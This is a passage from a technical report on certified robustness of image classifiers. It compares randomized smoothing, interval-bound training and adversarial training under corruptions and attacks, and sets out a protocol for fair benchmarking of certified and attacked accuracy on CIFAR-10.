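Smoothed classifiers have the same problem. Jeong and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to test seven ways of training them, with σ = 0.25 and 100 images for each corruption and severity. They counted an abstention as an error. The table combines four of their results with those of Kireev and colleagues. MACER trains classifiers directly for larger certified radii. The last column is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

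| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 78% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 89% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 89% |
| Smoothed, noise only | 76.6% | 64.4% | 84% |
| Smoothed, SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 63.7% | 87% |
| Smoothed, MACER | 79.5% | 68.8% | 87% |
| Smoothed, CAT-RS | 76.3% | 70.1% | 92% |

CAT-RS keeps the largest share of its clean accuracy, but it is still less accurate than the ordinary network. The two studies used different architectures, and the samples of 100 images make the smoothed figures rough. CAT-RS scored slightly higher on images with Gaussian noise (76.8%) than on the clean test set, probably because the sampled images were a little easier. These problems could change the order of methods with similar scores, but they probably don't explain the gap of about 13 points between CAT-RS and the best adversarially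 trained network.

Methods with higher certified accuracy did not reliably have higher corrupted accuracy either. SmoothAdv certifies 57.0% of clean test images at radius 0.5 and noise-only training certifies 42.2%, yet their corrupted accuracies differ by less than a percentage point. Across all seven methods, the Spearman correlation with corrupted accuracy is 0.61 for certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 0.71 for clean accuracy. (These coefficients were calculated for this report from the published figures.) Seven methods are too few to establish which is the better predictor, but certified accuracy has no visible advantage over clean accuracy.

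### Why fog and contrast differ from noise

A smoothed classifier copes well with noise because it already adds noise of σ = 0.25 to every copy of an image. The variances of independent noises add, so if the image arrives with noise of σ = 0.04, the total noise in each copy is √(0.25² + 0.04²), or about 0.253, and the network classifies almost the same kind of image as before.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, sorted the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C into three groups by the spatial frequencies they change most, relative to clean images. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad patterns such as the brightness of the sky, and high frequencies are fine detail. The high-frequency group contains the noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, the middle group contains the blurs and elastic distortion,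 and the low-frequency group contains brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast.

For a classifier trained with Gaussian noise, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.461 for clean images, 0.435 for high-frequency corruptions, 0.353 for mid-frequency corruptions and 0.301 for low-frequency corruptions. On ImageNet, it fell more steeply, from 0.600 for clean images to 0.155 for low-frequency corruptions. SmoothAdv and MACER had larger radii on clean CIFAR-10 images but showed the same decline.

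The groups differ in more than frequency, so a more controlled experiment varied only frequency. It added a single wave pattern with an ℓ2 length of 4 to each image. Under all three training methods, the average certified radius stayed high for fine patterns but was below 0.3 for medium and broad ones. Distance from the original image can't explain this difference, since every pattern had the same length.

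Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the weakness against fog to the training noise. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so a pattern ten times as fine has about a hundredth of the power. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, so noise with 1% of a broad pattern's power barely affects that pattern but matches the power of one ten times as fine. A network trained on such noise learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog changes.

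This explains most of the results but not the one for brightness. Brightness is a low-frequency corruption, yet it reduced the average radius only from 0.461 to 0.439, while fog reduced it to 0.187 and contrast to 0.137.

Lowering the contrast also shrinks the differences between pixel values. If they shrink to a fifth, smoothing noise of σ = 0.25 hides as much of the picture as noise of σ = 1.25 would hide of the original. In the experiments of Jeong and colleagues, noise-only training with σ = 1 reaches only 47.1% clean accuracy, so it isn't surprising that their noise-only classifier with σ = 0.25 gets just 39.4% on low-contrast images. A similar effect probably harms networks with adversarial or interval-bound training, even though they add no noise when they classify. Their training makes them insensitive to small differences in pixel values, and the features of a low-contrast image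 are small differences.

Part of the fall in certified radius is unavoidable for the same reason. If contrast shrinks to a fifth, images of different classes move closer together, so even a perfect classifier would have smaller certified radii. Sun, Mehra and colleagues argue that the low-frequency corruptions aren't simply too difficult, because networks trained for corruption robustness stay accurate on them. But staying accurate is easier than keeping a large radius. In the results of Jeong and colleagues, fog reduced the noise-only classifier's average radius by 54% and its accuracy by 32%, so the fall in radius exaggerates a real weakness.

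### Changing the training images

If noise training neglects low frequencies, training on images altered at all frequencies should help. Sun, Mehra and colleagues designed FourierMix for this purpose. It breaks each training image into wave patterns, randomly changes the strength and position of each one, and reassembles the image. It then mixes the result with shifted or rotated versions of the original. An extra loss term trains the network to give the same answer for an image and its altered versions.

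The table gives average certified radius on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25. The middle column is for a network trained only on noisy copies, with an added loss term to encourage consistent answers.

| Test images | Noise only | Noise, consistent answers | FourierMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.448 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.471 | 0.492 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.485 | 0.517 |
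| Frost | 0.347 | 0.378 | 0.432 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.275 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.185 | 0.220 |

The last two networks have the same average radius on clean images and almost the same under noise, but FourierMix has a clearly larger one under frost, fog and low contrast. Certificates on clean images don't predict this difference. Even FourierMix loses almost half of its radius in fog.

Success on one set of corruptions may not carry over to another. On CIFAR-10-C, training with AutoAugment, a learned selection of image edits, gave a slightly larger average radius than noise-only training (0.372 against 0.363), but on a second set of ten different corruptions it gave a slightly smaller one (0.304 against 0.314). Sun, Mehra and colleagues think AutoAugment did well on CIFAR-10-C partly because its edits overlap with the corruptions there. They also built 192 test sets that together cover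 the whole range of frequencies, and the ranking of several methods changed with the frequency.

### Certificates for blur, rotation and other transformations

Researchers can certify a classifier against blur directly, rather than rely on a small certified ball around each image to cover it. They then define robustness by a parameter of the transformation, such as the angle of rotation or the strength of blur, instead of by the distance between images. The label must stay the same for every parameter value up to a limit, however much the pixels change.

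Randomized smoothing extends to this definition. To certify against shifts, for example, the classifier labels many randomly shifted copies of the image and takes a vote. Two shifts in a row equal a single shift, provided the image wraps around at the edges so that nothing is lost. The shifts therefore add up as noise and perturbation do in ordinary smoothing, so the same formula for the radius holds, with σ and the radius measured in pixels of shift. If σ is 10 pixels and the top two labels get 90% and 10% of the vote, the label is certified for shifts of up to about 12.8 pixels. Certification against Gaussian blur works similarly.

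Many kinds of damage don't combine so neatly. Pixelating an image twice, for instance, is generally not the same as pixelating it once with another setting. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, handle such cases by training a second network to imitate the damage. This network encodes the damage parameter and the image separately, adds the two encodings, and turns the sum into a damaged image. The method adds random noise to the encoding as well as to the parameter. The certified limit becomes

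R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2M), with M = max √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

As in ordinary smoothing, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two labels. σ₁ is the noise in the parameter, σ₂ is the noise in the encoding, and D measures how far the damage departs from simple addition. When D is zero, M is 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the one for ordinary smoothing. A larger D gives a smaller limit. More noise in the encoding counteracts this but makes the image harder to classify.

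The guarantee depends on how accurate the imitating network is. Hao and colleagues prove that the true limit is at least R(1 − Aε), where ε is the network's largest error and A is a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier. The computation also has to find the true maximum M, because an underestimate would make the certified limit too large, as an underestimated Lipschitz constant would.

Smoothed classifiers were certified on CIFAR-10 and then attacked with a version of PGD that searches for the most harmful parameter. The table starts with an ordinary network's accuracy under the same kind of attack.

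| Transformation | Ordinary network, attacked | GSmooth, certified | GSmooth, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 9.6% | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| Shift | 4.2% | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 3.4% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Rotation, up to 10° | 65.4% | 65.6% | 68.4% |
| Pixelation | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.2% |
| Rotational blur | 33.1% | 39.7% | 45.0% |
| Defocus blur | 16.6% | 25.0% | 25.5% |

Certified and attacked accuracy differ by at most 5.3 points, so these certificates capture most of the classifiers' real robustness. In every row, certified accuracy is higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. A stronger attack could only increase that lead, although for rotation it is only 0.2 points.

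Hao and colleagues also compared GSmooth with AugMix on six corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. AugMix trains on random mixtures of edited images and gives no certificate. GSmooth was more accurate on the four blurs, by between 2 and 9 points, and on pixelation, with 76.7% against 50.9%. AugMix was more accurate on brightness, with 82.4% against 72.1%, even though GSmooth can certify against brightness changes. GSmooth's accuracy was between 70% and 78% on all six corruptions, which suggests that its accuracy on undamaged images may limit its accuracy on corrupted ones.

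Using such a certificate requires knowing in advance what kind of change to expect. A guarantee for rotation doesn't cover fog, and separate guarantees for rotation and blur don't cover an image with both. Hao and colleagues did not certify robustness to fog, snow or frost, the weather corruptions that smoothed classifiers handle poorly.

### Large certificates for wrong labels

An ordinary certificate can also mislead when an image has been heavily altered before it reaches the classifier. The certificate covers a ball around the image the classifier receives, and it can be valid even if the predicted label is wrong.

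Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that this gap is easy to exploit. They altered images smoothly, in ways that people hardly notice but that move each image well outside the original's certified ball. The classifier then gave the altered image the wrong label and issued a certificate for it. They point out that the certificate was still technically correct, because images near the altered one got the same wrong label.

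Two images that look alike can have certificates for different labels. If the original has a certified radius of 0.30 and the altered image has one of 0.35 with a different label, the certified balls around them can't overlap, so the images must be at least 0.65 apart. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that distance changes each pixel value by only about 3 levels out of 255.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the misclassified altered images had a mean certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Anyone who took a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy label would therefore have trusted the altered images more. On ImageNet with the same σ, the altered images had the smaller mean radius, 0.38 compared with 0.61, so an unusually small radius might be a useful warning there. But the radii of natural images also vary a lot, and many altered images would have radii within the normal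 range.

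## Running a fair comparison

Many of the networks compared so far differ in size, data or tuning as well as training method, and these differences can also change certified accuracy, attacked accuracy or both. If a difference raises both, the two measures will seem related even when the training methods did not cause the relationship, while a difference that raises only one can hide a real relationship.

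### What to match

Network width alone can change a ranking. Ladner and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks trained with MTL-IBP for ℓ∞ radius 2/255, one with the standard seven-layer design and one with a wider version of it. The standard network has 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy, and the wider one has 85.37% and 60.28%. A researcher who tested a new method on the standard network and used the wider one as the baseline could report a gain of almost six points in certified accuracy even if the method were no better than MTL-IBP.

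Architecture also affects how much robust training seems to reduce clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 points. With exact matches alone, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points.

Generated images help adversarial training more than certified training, so the gap between the two depends on how many of these images both receive. Pooling results from many papers may also produce a correlation that mostly reflects computing budgets. A group with a large budget tends to use bigger networks and more data for everything it trains, which can raise both accuracies.

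Data augmentation matters most for corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to half of their training images, accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose by about ten points without any certification. If a certified method also trains with noise, the resulting gain can be mistaken for a benefit of certification, while adding noise only to the adversarial baseline's training can hide a real benefit.

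Giving every method the same number of epochs isn't necessarily fair. Training on interval bounds needs a long period in which the radius grows slowly, while long adversarial training can overfit and reduce accuracy under attack. An adversarial baseline that trains for too long makes the certified networks look better. It is safer to set the same maximum for all methods and stop each one where it performs best on held-out images.

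Certificates and attacks have to use the same norm, and the test radius can change which defence ranks higher. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots accuracy against radius and shows pairs of defences where the one that leads at the usual AutoAttack radius falls behind at larger radii. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that PGD training suits particular radii. Neither training at 8/255 alone nor training over a range of radii did consistently well when the test radius changed.

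The training radius can differ from the test radius. Mao and colleagues got their best SABR network for tests at 2/255 by training at 3/255, so it makes sense to tune the training radius like any other setting.

### How retuning shrank the reported gains

Certified training takes a lot of computation, so researchers who propose a new method often copy the results of older methods from earlier papers. The new method then benefits from more careful tuning and sometimes from a stronger verifier. Poor tuning usually lowers both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so uneven tuning can also create a correlation between the two.

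Some published leads shrank when Mao and colleagues retrained and tuned every method for CTBench. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published certified error (100% minus certified accuracy) was 6.90% for plain IBP and 6.38% for the best recent methods, a gap of 52 test images. After retuning, IBP had an error of 6.20% and the new leader, TAPS, had 6.05%, a gap of 15 images.

Even that 15-image difference could be due to chance. Averaged over three random seeds, TAPS certified 93.90% of images and IBP 93.82%, and each method's result varied by about 0.1 percentage points from seed to seed.

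On CIFAR-10, retuning cut MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP from 0.47 points to 0.13 at radius 8/255, but only from 10.4 points to 8.4 at 2/255. The newer methods are therefore a real improvement at the smaller radius.

Most of IBP's gain on MNIST came from tuning. The published settings gave 93.10% in the original code and 93.18% in CTBench's corrected code, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that one can't generally separate the effect of tuning from that of the corrections, because the corrections made it possible to tune settings that had been fixed before.

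The choice of code can matter much more than this. On a five-layer network, IBP certified 92.88% in CTBench's code and 81.81% in another group's code with the same settings. That comparison favours CTBench, because its developers had tuned the settings with their own code.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Even if every method gets equal tuning effort, researchers still have to choose what to tune for. Most certified methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as α in MTL-IBP or the box size in SABR. Tuning for certified accuracy alone, as Mao and colleagues did, sometimes lowers clean accuracy considerably.

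Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare methods by their whole Pareto front. A setting is on the front if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Their search has four steps:

1. Choose a wide range for every setting of a method, including the learning rate, the training schedule, the training radius and the trade-off parameter.
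2. Train networks with ten random settings. Then fit a statistical model that predicts clean and certified accuracy, and use it to pick each new setting to try, up to 100 in total. Repeat the search with three random seeds, for 300 trained networks per method.
3. During the search, estimate certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers.
4. Combine the three fronts, drop near-duplicates, and verify the remaining networks with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

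The effort is similar to CTBench's, which took up to 250 evaluations. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for the setting that Kaulen and colleagues picked from each front to compare with CTBench.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255: CTBench | Pareto search | TinyImageNet, 1/255: CTBench | Pareto search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
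| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

In CTBench, MTL-IBP has higher clean and certified accuracy than SABR on both datasets. After the wider search, neither method is better overall. On TinyImageNet, SABR has 2.4 points more clean accuracy and MTL-IBP has 3.3 points more certified accuracy. The Pareto fronts for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show a weaker version of the same pattern, with SABR better where clean accuracy is high and MTL-IBP slightly better on certified accuracy. SABR's large gain on TinyImageNet may be due to its box size. CTBench mostly kept the published box sizes and otherwise only increased them, whereas the new search tried sizes from 0.1% to 50% of the full radius.

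CROWN-IBP gained the most on CIFAR-10, and its certified accuracy now trails MTL-IBP's by 3.6 points instead of 7.3. Tuning may not explain the whole gain, because Kaulen and colleagues also left out a shortcut that makes CROWN-IBP faster but less accurate.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and their differences are modest. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP do best where certified accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled.

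Training an old method better can matter as much as using a new one. The MTL-IBP network in the 2026 competition reached 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, higher than the 65.20% that Melis and colleagues reported for AD-CERT. Its creators used the same training software as Kaulen and colleagues.

The fast verifiers are a weak point of the search. For the MTL-IBP settings on the 2/255 front, the rank correlation between certified accuracy from the fast verifiers and from α,β-CROWN was only 0.33, compared with 0.98 at 8/255. The search may therefore have missed good MTL-IBP settings that only a strong verifier can certify. The 0.33 is a rough estimate because it comes from ten settings.

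Like most groups in this field, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. When they tuned on a fifth of the training images instead, every front at 2/255 was worse. They take this as evidence that published results are inflated. If the networks also trained on a fifth less data, that would explain part of the drop.

To show whether certificates predict accuracy under attack or corruption, a Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy needs an additional axis for each. Melis and colleagues already report AutoAttack accuracy alongside clean and certified accuracy. The extra axes would also change which settings are worth keeping. Kaulen and colleagues excluded settings with less than 25% certified accuracy at 8/255, which rules out networks that resist attacks well but are hard to certify.

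### Variation between random seeds

Two networks trained with identical settings still differ, because a random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different seeds and stopped each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. At ℓ∞ radius 0.007, it certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks, while clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points.

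Le and Cao repeated this with ten networks trained to detect frost in photographs of Mars. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius. They also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and the largest improvement in any of them was 9.85 points. They conclude that improvements of this size are unconvincing.

That conclusion goes too far, because Le and Cao trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy and no certified method. Results from certified training vary much less between seeds. Over three seeds, the largest standard deviation in certified accuracy was 0.68 points in CTBench and 0.5 points in the experiments of Kaulen and colleagues.

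The choice of radius also explains much of the spread on MNIST. Average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If the radius at which a network's certificates run out varies by 0.001 between seeds, certified accuracy at a fixed radius will therefore vary by about 30 points. Near such a steep drop, comparing the radii at which networks reach, say, 50% certified accuracy is more informative.

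Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that does well on one set of images does well on another. They split the 100 images in half and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius on MNIST, but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on the Mars images. Le and Cao infer that picking the best seed may not produce a network that is better on new images.

Picking the best seed is bad practice, but the low correlations on the Mars images are weak evidence. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.40 to 0.79. Each half also had only 50 images, too few to reliably measure differences of about six points between networks.

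Even small variation between seeds matters when methods score similarly. Mao and colleagues note that earlier papers ran three seeds and reported the best result. The best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, which would add 0.3 points to MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255. STAPS ranks fifth of the six certified methods in CTBench's main results at 8/255, which use one seed, but first when results are averaged over three seeds. Any rank correlation computed from those single-seed results is therefore sensitive to the choice of seed.

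### Verifiers, attacks and undecided images

Changing only the verifier can reverse the correlation between certified and attacked accuracy. For the six CIFAR-10 networks that Mao and colleagues certified with three verifiers at 2/255, comparing each ranking with the ranking under attack gives these Spearman coefficients, which the paper itself does not report:

| Verifier | Correlation with attacked accuracy |
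|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.00 |
| Intervals, with linear bounds at the end | −0.94 |
| Branch and bound | 1.00 |

Interval analysis, a fast verification method, certifies the most images for the most strongly regularised networks, which do worst under attack. A study that used only a fast verifier like this one would conclude that networks with more certified images are less robust.

Strong verifiers agree much more closely. On one CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, two branch-and-bound tools, MN-BaB and OVAL, gave different results for only 15 of 10,000 images. The choice of verifier matters more on hard images. The 2026 competition included 60 tasks from networks trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had taken over 100 seconds or timed out on most of them. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in 27 tasks, NeuralSAT in 16 and PyRAT in 6.

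A short verification time limit is usually enough to rank networks trained on interval bounds. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, almost the same settings stayed on the fronts. Verifying the MTL-IBP front at 2/255 then took 208 hours instead of 1,311.

An image is undecided if the verifier runs out of time on it. Certified accuracy counts it as a failure, and attacked accuracy counts it as a success if no attack has worked, but neither outcome has been established. In the competition report, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image and left 6.58% of images undecided for the standard MTL-IBP network and 14.33% for the wider one. The standard network's true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network has fewer images proved robust but could still be the more robust of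 the two. Reports should give the shares of images proved robust, misclassified or successfully attacked, and undecided for each network.

Branch and bound also searches for counterexamples, so it can serve as an attack alongside AutoAttack. On the 60 competition tasks, a deliberately simple tool that combined PGD with fast bounds found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, so the more complex methods in α,β-CROWN helped with proofs but not with finding counterexamples. The simplest fair rule is to run both AutoAttack and the verifier's search on every network and count an attack on an image as successful if either finds a counterexample.

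Checking whether the attack has converged is also useful. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AutoAttack as its main measure and adds PGD with 20 and with 100 steps. If the longer attack fools the network on many more images, 20 steps were too few, and 100 may be too few as well.

A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence, so a fair test also includes an attack designed for that defence. For a smoothed classifier, this attack targets the vote, as SmoothAdv does. Gradient masking is another reason to adapt the attack.

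Running an attack at ℓ∞ radius 0.5 can reveal whether it is failing on a CIFAR-10 classifier. At this radius, the ball around every test image contains the same uniformly grey image, because no pixel value is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. A deterministic network gives the grey image a single label, which is correct for only 10% of the test images, so the network can be robust on at most 10% of them. If more than 10% survive the attack, it has missed adversarial examples.

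### A protocol for one architecture

To test whether certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicts accuracy on attacked and corrupted images, a reasonable procedure with the seven-layer network would be as follows.

1. **Data.** Hold out 5,000 training images for tuning and leave the test images until the end. Use the same flips and shifts for every method, and no generated images.
2. **Methods.** Train with at least ten methods, including several adversarial ones, several based on interval bounds and a gradient penalty. With six methods, a Spearman coefficient has to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. With ten, 0.65 is enough.
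3. **Tuning.** Allow 100 trials per method at each of two target radii, 2/255 and 8/255. Keep the setting with the highest certified accuracy and the setting with the highest accuracy under PGD, and analyse the two groups separately. Otherwise the choice of objective could decide the result.
4. **Seeds.** Retrain each chosen setting with five new seeds and report the mean and spread. If certified accuracy varies as much as MTL-IBP's did in CTBench (0.37 points), this is enough to detect a difference of about half a point between two methods.
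5. **Certificates.** Run α,β-CROWN on the same 2,000 test images for every network, with 100 seconds per image and identical hardware. At 2/255 this would take about 4 hours for an MTL-IBP network and up to 40 for a PGD-trained one, where nearly every image that survives the attacks will run out of time.
6. **Attacks.** Combine AutoAttack, 100-step PGD and the verifier's counterexamples at the target radius. Repeat the first two at one and a half times and twice that radius, and in the ℓ2 norm.
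7. **Corruptions.** Measure accuracy on all 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at every severity. Report the accuracy itself as well as the share of clean accuracy kept, and give noise, blur, weather and digital effects separately.
8. **Correlation.** Average each method's results over its seeds, then compute Spearman's coefficient between certified accuracy and each of the other measures. For a 95% interval, draw methods at random with replacement, recompute the coefficient several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the values.

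The intervals will be wide. With ten methods, a coefficient of 0.6 has an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.89. Adding more seeds would barely narrow it, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of methods.

Attacks beyond the target radius are the more demanding test. For networks trained on interval bounds, certified and attacked accuracy at the target radius are often so close that they have to rank the networks in the same order, but the rankings can differ when the attacks use twice that radius.

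Certified accuracy also has to be a better predictor than clean accuracy, which takes seconds to measure. So far it does badly on this test. The table compares the earlier Spearman coefficients between certified and attacked accuracy with those between clean and attacked accuracy, calculated from the same CIFAR-10 results of Mao and colleagues.

| Methods | Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
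|---|---|---|---|
| Six certified | 2/255 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Six certified | 8/255 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Six certified, PGD and EDAC | 2/255 | −0.16 | 0.98 |
| Six certified, PGD and EDAC | 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

Clean accuracy predicts this well only because all eight methods train for robustness. An ordinary network has the highest clean accuracy but almost no accuracy under attack. But among robustly trained networks, certified accuracy is clearly a worse predictor than clean accuracy in both rows that include adversarial training. The differences in the other two rows are too small to mean much with six methods.

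The evidence would therefore count against prediction if the coefficient for certified accuracy were no higher than the one for clean accuracy, both under attack at the larger radii and on corrupted images. For a fair test, the researchers should fix this rule before looking at the test images and apply it separately to the certified methods and to all methods together.

Suppose that, at the same radius, network A has higher certified accuracy but network B has higher attacked accuracy. This reversal counts against certified accuracy as a predictor of attack results, but it can't prove that B is more robust. To prove that, B's certified accuracy would have to exceed A's attacked accuracy. This is impossible because A's attacked accuracy is at least as high as its certified accuracy, which is already higher than B's. Only deciding more of the undecided images could settle which network is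 more robust.
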